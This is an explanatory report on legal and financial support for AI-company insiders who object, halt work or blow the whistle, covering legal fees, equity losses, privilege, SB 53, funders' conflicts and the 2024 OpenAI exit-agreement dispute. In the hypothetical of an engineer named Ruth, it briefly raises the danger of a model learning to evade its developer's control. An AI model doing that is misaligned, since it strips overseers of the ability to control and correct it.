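# Outside legal and financial support for AI insiders who object or report

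## What an AI insider can lose by objecting or reporting

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, and the people who work there usually learn of a system's dangers before anyone else. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of that work. Insiders who conclude that a system is unsafe, or that their employer is hiding something, can object or report it, but they may lose their job, a large holding of company shares, and more. A small field of outside support has developed, including lawyers who work for free, nonprofits that give advice and money, encrypted reporting systems, and proposals for a kind of insurance. How much this support helps an insider depends on what they did and what they lost by doing it.

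### Four acts

The mildest course is to object internally, to a manager, a safety team or the board. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which directs AI staff to legal and financial support, warns in *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* that even this may expose someone to retaliation. Retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, legal action and any other harm that an employer inflicts on a person for objecting or reporting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders cannot determine whether they did, and Sayidali and her co-authors think that almost nobody in the executive's position could prove retaliation.

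In a safety halt, the insider goes further and stops the training or release of a system, or refuses to approve it, because of a danger. This can delay a product on which the company has spent heavily, which gives the employer a motive to replace the insider. But the insider may not have told anyone anything new, so laws that protect people for passing on information may not clearly apply.

Disclosure means passing on information about a danger or wrongdoing. It can happen inside the company, but the legal risk grows when the information goes outside, and that risk depends on who receives it. Under the federal rule described in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers, an insider may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The rule usually doesn't cover telling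 a journalist.

Finally, an insider can resign in order to speak. The employer can then no longer dismiss them, but their salary stops at once and any duty of confidentiality normally continues.

People often move from one of these acts to another. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information). Famous cases are not typical, though, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who reported without success and people who kept quiet.

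A much larger sample comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the money. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined the lawsuits of 897 employees who had first complained internally. Of these employees, 37% reported being fired and only about 20% reported no retaliation. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and an employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem would have had no reason to sue. So neither study shows how likely an AI researcher is to face retaliation for raising a concern at a meeting. They are better evidence of what happens once a dispute has escalated.

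### Legal fees

AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000 and links to a Fedweek article, *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*, as its source. The article reports that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed 21 Department of Veterans Affairs employees who had settled retaliation complaints. One of them wrote of spending $20,000 on lawyers and losing a home. GAO also quotes a bill of $40,000, but the article gives a figure only for the $20,000 bill, so it doesn't support the top of AIWI's range.

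The top of the range, $200,000, is still a reasonable guess at the cost of an expensive case, though it is not a measured upper limit. An undated guide from Chicago-Kent College of Law estimates that an employment case that settles just before trial takes 200 to 250 hours of a lawyer's time. At the guide's hourly rates of $75 to $350, the bill would be between $15,000 and $87,500. To reach $200,000 in 250 hours, a lawyer would have to charge $800 an hour, which is plausible for a senior lawyer in San Francisco today, and a full trial takes longer. An AI insider might also need advice on trade secrets and share agreements that a hospital employee would not.

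### Salary and later career

An insider can lose salary between jobs. Dey and colleagues traced 89 of their whistleblowers on a professional networking site and found an average gap of 1.1 years, and 1.4 years for rank-and-file staff. In 52% of cases, the next job was at least as good as the old one. Another 21% went to work for themselves, and 35% changed industry.

AIWI puts the longer-lasting damage at 7 to 10% lower annual income. It cites no source for this, but the figure almost certainly comes from the False Claims Act research, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos. The same page links to a summary of that paper, which reports a fall of 7.3 to 8.6%. The researchers compared 86 whistleblowers with 86 colleagues of similar age and position at the same firms, one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. They had no access to anyone's pay, so they used the median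 income of the neighbourhood where each person lived.

That method is defensible for the people in the study, who earned about $75,000 a year on average and lost $5,500 to $6,500 of it. It works badly for AI staff. A researcher whose annual pay drops from $1.2 million to $600,000 may well stay in the same house, so the neighbourhood's median income would not reflect the loss. The lawsuits also date from 1994 to 2012 and concern fraud against the government, for which a whistleblower can receive a reward. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to offset much of the lost income, although it took four years to arrive on average. An insider who warns of a danger that involves no fraud cannot expect such a reward.

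It is also unclear whether AI insiders do worse than 7 to 10%. Few companies build frontier systems, so an insider whom two or three of them refuse to hire has lost most of the market. But the skills are scarce. AIWI notes that William Saunders, who left OpenAI and testified to the US Senate about AI oversight, now works at Anthropic, and that Shane Jones, who publicly criticised the safety of a Microsoft image generator, still works at Microsoft. AIWI chose these examples to encourage people, so they show that recovery is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

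### Equity

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares. The company promises a block of equity at the start, and the employee earns it in instalments, a process called vesting. Vested equity belongs to the employee, but an employee who resigns or is dismissed normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

Suppose a company grants a new researcher 4,800 shares worth $250 each, or $1.2 million in all. The shares vest over four years at 100 a month, except that the first 600 vest together after six months.

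| Researcher leaves after | Shares kept | Shares lost | Loss at $250 a share | Loss at $500 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 4,800 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 6 months | 600 | 4,200 | $1.05 million | $2.1 million |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 2,400 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4 years | 4,800 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Researchers who wait before leaving give up fewer unvested shares, but a rising share price can cancel out that reduction. If the price doubles, a researcher who leaves after two years gives up $1.2 million, which is what the whole grant was worth on the first day. Many employers also add new grants along the way so that long-serving staff always have unvested shares to lose. The table overstates the loss because unvested shares are payment for work the researcher has not yet done, and a new employer may offer shares of its own. The real loss is the difference between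 the two pay packages, which will be small for someone who moves to a rival developer and very large for someone who moves to a university or a nonprofit.

Current pay makes these sums realistic. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average that year at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* splits this into £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, or roughly £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts Anthropic's wage costs at more than $100,000 per employee per month. These figures are averages of company spending, and a few very large packages can pull them far above what most staff receive. Contractors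 may have no equity. Still, AIWI's highest figure for legal fees is less than two months of Anthropic's average wage cost. The lawyer's bill may be one of the smaller losses for a well-paid researcher, but it could be the largest for a contractor.

Even vested shares may be hard to sell, because staff at a private company mostly have to wait for it to arrange a sale. Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* (2026) that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out US$14 billion. But the company decides when such a sale takes place and who may take part. In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put vested equity itself at risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, stood to lose nearly $2 million by refusing to sign them. A stock market listing would reduce a company's control over sales, usually after a waiting period. Anthropic applied for one on 26 October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*.

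### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at the company for four months and that staff must stay for six before any shares vest. Fortune's headline instead says he was at the lab for three years. By his own account, then, he left without any Anthropic equity, like the researcher in the first row of the table. Mills does not say how much the equity was worth.

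Coxon resigned and lost the shares through an ordinary vesting rule that would have applied to anyone who left that week for any reason. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared that competition would push companies to cut corners later. A lawyer looking for a retaliation claim would find no punishment or report of wrongdoing to base it on, so help with suing Anthropic would not have been useful to Coxon.

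He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which presumably made the decision easier to afford. That equity also complicates his claim that the loss made him independent ("I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation"), because he still gains if OpenAI's valuation rises. A colleague on the same terms with no earlier shares, or with a family to support on one salary, would have faced a harder choice at month four and had a strong reason to wait until month six.

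### Health, family and security

The best-known figures on health come from drug-fraud cases. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello studied 26 whistleblowers for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, and Bankhead (2010) summarised the results. Thirteen reported stress-related illness, six divorced or had severe marital problems, and at least eight suffered financial ruin, such as foreclosure or the loss of retirement savings. Their median reward was $3 million, but they generally felt the money had not been worth it. Even so, 22 thought they had done something important.

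Dey and colleagues found no increase in divorce when they compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues, which suggests that some of those marriages would have failed anyway. They could not see medical records, so their study neither supports nor weakens the evidence on stress. It seems safest to treat damage to health as common in long disputes and damage to family life as unproven.

Threats to personal safety are rarer. Four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers received death threats, and the bias towards famous cases matters most here because fame helps attract threats. But an AI insider whose post reaches 100 million people is also famous, and may face a similar risk. AIWI lists digital security, relocation and mental health care among the costs a serious case can bring.

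### Why the law leaves a gap

Many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no legal violation. California's main whistleblower statute, which covers most of the people who build frontier systems, protects only those who report one. The state's newer AI law, SB 53, covers some lawful dangers, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, only those that threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Even protected insiders can usually seek compensation only after they have suffered retaliation. Nine of the 21 employees in GAO's survey waited between two and six years for a settlement.

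## What a lawyer does for an insider, and who pays

Much of the help a lawyer can give an insider has to come before the employer reacts, while the insider can still choose what to put in writing, whom to tell and which documents to leave alone. After a dismissal, the lawyer has to work with what the insider has already done.

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, works on the safety team of a large AI company in San Francisco. She has been there for two years and has 2,400 unvested shares worth $600,000. The company needs her approval before it starts a big training run. She thinks the new model may learn to evade the company's control, and her team has not finished testing for this. Her manager wants the run to start on Monday, and Ruth intends to refuse.

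Much of the advice Ruth gets will depend on the company's published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own breaks state law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. If the framework requires the test before training, Ruth has a legal violation to report. If it allows the test to come later, the run may be lawful even if it is dangerous.

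### The first conversation

AIWI recommends talking to a lawyer before doing anything, including complaining internally, and lists three organisations that offer a first consultation without asking for a name. Ruth will probably still have to name her employer early on, because the lawyer must check for a conflict of interest. She should use her own phone. Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers, repeatedly warns people never to contact it from a work device, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

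Attorney-client privilege generally covers this conversation, even if the lawyer never takes the case. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff set out the usual test. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice.

Privilege protects what Ruth and her lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. If Ruth emails her lawyer about the unfinished test, the company normally can't demand the email, but it can still question her under oath about the test and demand any internal memo she attached. An ordinary document doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer. Privilege also doesn't cover a request for help in committing a crime.

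Ruth can also lose the protection by sharing the advice with someone else. Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence and then passed the results to his lawyers. Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the 31 documents because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass on users' data, and the lawyers had not asked Heppner to use Claude. Heppner had also waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into the chatbot. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* reports that another court reached the opposite conclusion on the same day in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, so the law is unsettled. Still, an AI engineer is more likely than most people to draft a complaint with a chatbot, which may belong to the company she is complaining about.

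Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, because privilege can extend to a professional who works as the lawyer's agent. This matters for Ruth because few employment lawyers can judge whether a model might evade control. Her lawyer can bring in a technical expert under privilege. If she approaches the expert herself, their conversation may not be protected, and neither may her conversations with friends or with support staff who are not working for a lawyer.

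### Contracts and shares

Next, the lawyer reads Ruth's employment contract and share agreements. These may let the company cancel or buy back her vested shares, give her only a short time to use her options after she leaves, or require her to take disputes to private arbitration. The lawyer will also tell her not to sign exit papers on the day she leaves. Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the OpenAI exit terms that put vested equity at risk would have barred former staff from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

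Some contractual limits on reporting are unenforceable. SB 53's whistleblower section, as published on FindLaw, bars developers from using contracts to stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth almost certainly qualifies, but a security engineer might not, and contractors are excluded.

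The lawyer should also ask about her immigration status. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job may lose the right to stay in the country. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers does not address this risk.

### Documents and trade secrets

Most lawyers would tell Ruth not to copy the test plan to a personal drive. The plan may be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter sets a maximum prison sentence of ten years for stealing trade secrets. But prosecutors would have to prove that Ruth meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and that she intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A sincere warning is unlikely to meet that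 test, so a civil lawsuit from the company is the more realistic threat.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created the federal immunity for confidential disclosures to lawyers and officials, now 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). It protects Ruth from federal and state trade secret claims if she makes such a disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar safeguards.

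Contractors get this immunity too, although SB 53 doesn't cover them. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. A company that doesn't can still sue an employee, but it can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from her under the federal act. Checking the agreement for this notice is one of the first things a lawyer can do.

The immunity covers disclosure but doesn't excuse unlawful access, so Ruth can't safely open a folder she isn't allowed to access. It also applies only to claims under trade secret law, so the company could still argue that she broke her contract.

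The immunity is a poor fit for a lawful but dangerous project. If the framework requires the test before training, Ruth suspects a violation and can show her lawyer the plan. If the run is lawful, she could argue that she was still investigating a suspected violation, because she consulted the lawyer to find out whether the run was legal. That argument seems reasonable for a first meeting, but it becomes much weaker once the lawyer has told her the run is legal, and weaker still if she then sends the plan to an official because it alarms her. SB 53 does protect some warnings about lawful dangers from retaliation, and Ruth could argue that a trade secret lawsuit is retaliation, but the section contains no trade secret immunity.

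The practical solution is often to leave the secrets out. Ruth can report that the company is about to train a model without testing whether it can evade control, and she doesn't need to reveal how the model works. She can also tell her lawyer which documents exist and where they are, so an investigator can ask the company for them.

### The refusal and the report

Ruth's refusal is a safety halt, and the law treats it differently from a disclosure. California prohibits retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, which helps her if the run breaches the framework. If the run is lawful, the law gives her little protection for refusing to approve it.

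Her lawyer would therefore want her to send a short memo with the refusal. The memo should go to someone with the authority to fix the problem and explain the danger and why she believes it exists. If the company then fires her, she can argue that it punished her for a disclosure.

If the danger breaks no law, the harm described in the memo also has to meet SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. It must come from a single incident and by one of a few routes, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Ruth is concerned about a model evading control, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the harm could be that large. LawAI worries that this requirement will discourage people from reporting, because the scale of a new kind of harm is hard to estimate. A memo that sets out her reasoning that weekend is better evidence of her belief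 than an explanation she gives a year later.

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would lower this threshold by protecting people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", with no minimum number of deaths. The bill doesn't protect refusal, and Gitau and colleagues want to add protection for people who refuse orders they reasonably believe to be unlawful. That still wouldn't cover a refusal to approve a lawful run. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, though Sayidali and colleagues report that senators had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

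If her manager ignores the memo, Ruth has to decide where to go next. SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. But LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who used the channel. Ruth's report could identify her, because only a few people know about her unfinished test. She can instead report to California's Attorney General. The law doesn't require that office to keep her identity confidential, so her lawyer may send the report without naming her. A report to a member of Congress is less certain to be protected, because SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term. The law doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to a journalist.

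### After a dismissal

Suppose Ruth refuses and sends the memo, and three weeks later the company fires her for poor performance. Her lawyer can ask a court for an order that puts her back in her job while the case continues. Under the text on FindLaw, Ruth needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider how her dismissal could discourage colleagues from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The order may be the most valuable remedy for someone with unvested shares, since she could continue to earn them.

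At trial, Ruth would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The timing helps her because California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, though the employer can rebut this. It is less clear that the presumption extends to SB 53's protection for warnings about lawful dangers.

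An insider who wins her case might still not recover the value of her shares. Gitau and colleagues describe the law on unvested equity as unsettled. Courts have sometimes treated lost stock options as damages, but in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that options are not wages. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, so an award based only on salary would leave out around half of their pay.

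Now suppose Ruth calls a lawyer only after the company has fired her. She refused during a tense meeting and put nothing in writing. That evening she emailed the test plan to her personal account, and on her last day she signed an exit agreement in return for two months' pay.

She may still have a case, because telling her manager about the danger can count as a disclosure. But she has to prove what she told him, and the meeting notes and most of the witnesses are at the company. The emailed plan gives the company grounds for a claim against her and another explanation for dismissing her. Even if the company discovers the email only after dismissing her, a court may reduce her damages because of it. She may also have given up her right to sue altogether in the exit agreement, so the lawyer's first job could be to get her out of it.

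The company could have fired her even if she had called a lawyer early, but she would have had a memo and would not have copied files or signed a release.

### Four ways of paying

Ten hours of advice before the refusal would cost Ruth $8,000 at $800 an hour. At the same rate, a lawsuit over the dismissal could cost her $200,000 even if it settles just before trial. If she can't or won't pay this herself, she has four main alternatives, which cover different parts of the work.

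| | Advice before the refusal | Warning about a lawful danger | Lawsuit over the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro bono | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but a long case is a large donation |
| Contingency fee | Rarely | No, unless there is also a claim for money | Yes, if the likely damages are large |
| Fees recovered from the employer | No | No | Only if she wins or the employer agrees to pay in a settlement |
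| Third party | Yes | Yes | Up to the funder's limit |

Pro bono counsel suits the early work best, because a few donated hours can prevent an expensive mistake. But a free lawyer generally can't pay Ruth's mortgage. The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* comments say that lawyers may not subsidise a client's living expenses during a lawsuit, because this would encourage unnecessary cases and give the lawyer too large a stake in the result. Modest gifts to very poor clients are allowed, but a well-paid engineer would not qualify. Each state adapts these model rules. California lets a lawyer lend money to an existing client who promises in writing to repay it, but Ruth would still bear the loss when she repaid the loan.

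Contingency fees work well when the government pays a reward. In the main US programmes, a whistleblower receives 10 to 30% of what the government recovers. (Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower receives a 15 to 30% share and the lawyer takes an agreed part of it, although AIWI describes the whole share as the lawyer's fee.) If the government recovers $20 million, the whistleblower might get $2 million to $6 million. A lawyer who takes a third of that earns roughly $670,000 to $2 million, which is enough to justify taking a case that may well fail.

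Ruth's warning about a lawful training run would bring in no money. Even if the company breaches its framework, SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation and offers no reward for reporting it. If California paid her 30% of a maximum penalty, a lawyer's one-third share would be $100,000, less than the cost of a long case. A claim over her dismissal is more attractive to a contingency lawyer, because damages of $900,000 would produce a fee of $300,000. Psst's outside lawyers work on contingency when a worker sues and wins money, and otherwise pro bono (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*).

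The prospect of a reward can also affect the advice. A contingency lawyer has a financial reason to ask whether the company told investors that it always finishes safety tests before training, because such a statement could turn Ruth's concern into a securities fraud case. That might help her by bringing in a regulator with real powers and paying her a large award. It might also lead to months of work on investor documents while the training run continues.

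California courts may order an employer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a retaliation case, both under SB 53 and, as JD Supra reports, under the state's general whistleblower law. But the employer pays only at the end of the case, so someone else has to cover the costs until then. Fee awards also give lawyers no reason to provide early advice, since a lawyer who helps Ruth avoid dismissal has no case in which to recover a fee. Model Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association lets a lawyer share court-awarded fees with a nonprofit that recommended the lawyer, so a successful lawsuit can help pay for advice to the next insider.

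### When someone else pays the lawyer

A third party, such as a legal defence fund or a wealthy donor, can pay for all of this work, including the early advice. But the funder and the client may want different things. Model Rule 1.8(f) allows the arrangement only if the client gives informed consent, the funder does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the lawyer keeps the client's information confidential. Rule 5.4(c) also forbids lawyers to let the funder direct their professional judgment. California's version, Rule 1.8.6, generally requires the client's written consent, as the California Lawyers Association's *Ethical Issues When Fees Are Paid by Non-Clients* explains.

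Suppose a fund has spent $150,000 on Ruth's lawsuit. The company offers her $700,000 if she keeps the terms secret. She has a mortgage and wants to accept. The fund would prefer a public trial, where the company's documents could be revealed and other engineers might learn from the case.

Under the rules, Ruth decides whether to accept the offer. Her lawyer must bring it to her and advise her on her own interests, and may not tell the fund about it without her permission. The fund can't instruct the lawyer to reject it. The fund could threaten to stop paying, but that would not worry Ruth much, because accepting the offer ends the case. The danger would be a clause in the grant agreement requiring her to repay the $150,000 if she settles confidentially. Her lawyer should have checked the agreement for such a clause before she took the money.

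The rules help Ruth less in the reverse case, where she wants a trial and the fund wants to save money. They limit what her lawyer can do, but they don't oblige the fund to keep paying, and if it stops, she may have to settle. The best protection is a written commitment, made at the start, to pay for a defined stage of the case whatever she decides about settlement.

A conflict of interest is harder to deal with when the lawyer often works for the same fund. The North Carolina State Bar's *Establishing Boundaries* warns that a conflict may exist if the payer is one of the lawyer's regular clients. Such a lawyer may know what the fund wants without being told, and may hope for more work from it. Ruth can ask how much of the lawyer's income comes from the fund, and she can pay a lawyer with no connection to it for an hour or two to review the settlement offer.

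## Free counsel for former OpenAI employees in 2024

In the spring of 2024 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig began representing former OpenAI employees pro bono. They wanted to be able to criticise the company, but under its exit agreement they risked losing their shares or being sued if they did.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing staff since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered. More than 500 people may have signed. Since they couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders could easily assume they had no criticisms.

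The first employees to leave had no shares to lose, because OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit. Later staff held units, which were rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits. Their employment contracts said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" or give up even their vested units.

A lawyer posting on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum explained in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* why the release OpenAI asked departing employees to sign might not be enforceable. A general release normally waives the right to sue over events during the job, but OpenAI's version added a lifelong ban on criticism. A contract needs a promise from each side, and departing employees already owned their vested units, so OpenAI was offering nothing new in return. The lawyer thought OpenAI might still win if the employment contract defined "general release" unusually broadly,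 or if the company added a benefit, such as a promise not to disparage the employee. The analysis was tentative because the lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts.

The argument works only for equity that has already vested. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says OpenAI fired him in retaliation for a memo about poor security, just before his first shares were due to vest. It then offered him nearly $1 million in equity if he signed the exit papers, according to a summary of his account in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #8*. He refused. The agreement would have been harder to challenge if he had signed, because he would have received something he didn't already own.

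An employee reading the papers alone might not have thought of any of this, and OpenAI left little time to find a lawyer. Vox reported that the company gave at least one departing employee seven days to sign, although the original contract allowed 60.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, mostly forecasting how AI would develop, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of the equity's value, collected in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, range from $1.7 million to $2 million. By those estimates, the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left.

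He made this decision before Lessig was involved. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he thanked his wife, who shared the risk, and friends who had advised him. Some people had told him to sign and then criticise OpenAI anyway, because it would never dare to sue. He rejected this, partly because he feared a lawsuit and partly because he wanted to obey the law. "It mattered a lot to me that I was legally in the clear," he said.

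Because he hadn't signed the agreement, he was free to reveal that it existed. He still couldn't reveal much about OpenAI's work, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined remained in force.

### OpenAI's retreat

On 17 May Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the exit agreements. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published company documents, and Business Insider reported that these included incorporation papers from April 2023 signed by Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and two other executives took questions about the agreements at a staff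 meeting that day.

OpenAI gave way on 23 May and told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from those papers and to release former staff from it, except where the clause bound both sides.

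Lessig deserves little credit for OpenAI's reversal. Kokotajlo has said that Lessig offered his help after the Vox story, so no earlier than 17 May, and Lessig did not describe the representation publicly until June. He may have advised Kokotajlo privately in the six days before the reversal. But OpenAI began responding to Vox within hours, and Kokotajlo attributes the change, which let him keep his equity, to the "huge pressure" that followed the coverage.

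After OpenAI backed down, former employees still had questions for a lawyer. Some of the emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and now ran the AI evaluator METR, pointed out that the agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Jeremy Schlatter, an early employee, received a release from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. He wrote to the company for permission before telling anyone about the release. When *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed a release, although Mowshowitz quotes Piper as confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone.

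OpenAI also kept control over who could sell shares. In at least two sales it arranged, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. One former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever exclude people from a sale, and was still waiting for an answer when CNBC reported this in June.

### Lessig's clients and their options

Lessig founded Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences, and had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. After he took on Kokotajlo as a client, other former employees who were worried about speaking out contacted Kokotajlo, who referred them to Lessig. In early June Lessig wrote an opinion piece for CNN about his work for them. A week later he told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, that he had 15 clients, up from ten when he wrote the piece.

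Gazetteer SF describes all 15 as former employees. Mowshowitz, summarising the CNN piece, counts Kokotajlo and ten other "OpenAI employees", which matches the number of current and former OpenAI staff who signed a public letter that month. Lessig may therefore have been advising people who still worked at OpenAI, who would have had much more to lose.

Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was looking at "every legal option", including a lawsuit against OpenAI and new legislation. He hoped the company would make both unnecessary by giving his clients clear freedom to speak. He mainly argued that Kokotajlo was free to talk because California treats vested options as wages, which an employer can't withhold until a departing worker signs a ban on criticism. Lessig added that employees could lose this protection by agreeing to new restrictions, which made the argument most useful to people who hadn't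 yet signed.

The argument was reasonable but not safe, given the contrary ruling on stock options in *Shah v. Skillz*. OpenAI's profit units are a different kind of asset, so that ruling doesn't settle the matter. The EA Forum lawyer's argument doesn't depend on the ruling either, because the argument would apply to anything the employee already owned.

Lessig would not tell Gazetteer SF what he had advised his clients or how much risk he thought Kokotajlo was taking, but he said all of his clients worried about liability, even after Altman's promise. AIWI's history of the case, which runs into 2026, includes no lawsuit by the group against OpenAI. Lessig's work probably helped most by letting people who were considering a public statement find out beforehand what they could safely say. That benefit is hard to measure, but Kokotajlo's insistence on staying within the law suggests that it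 mattered to at least some of them.

### The right to warn

On 4 June, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the letter, and Lessig represented the group.

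The letter sets out four principles for AI companies to accept. Companies would not prohibit criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff discuss risks openly as long as trade secrets stay protected. They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. If a company has no adequate anonymous channel, employees would be free to take their concerns directly to the public.

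Lessig's argument for a right to warn starts from the fact that whistleblower law doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are legal. He compared the right to the fire alarms in a school. In a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Lessig and Patja's *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (2024), he also discussed how far the right should extend.

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer in Washington, thought the gap was smaller. In Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he argues that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions that would cover a valid warning about a catastrophe even if nobody had broken the law. This argument might work in court, but judges usually look for public policy in existing statutes, and few covered advanced AI in 2024. Relying on it would have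 been a considerable risk for an employee.

The fourth principle drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported some form of whistleblower protection but said the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in discussions of launches knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She was convincing about objections raised inside the company but didn't answer Achiam's point about leaks. Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the signatories, also thought the fourth principle went too far, though he considered protection from lawsuits and blacklisting a reasonable minimum.

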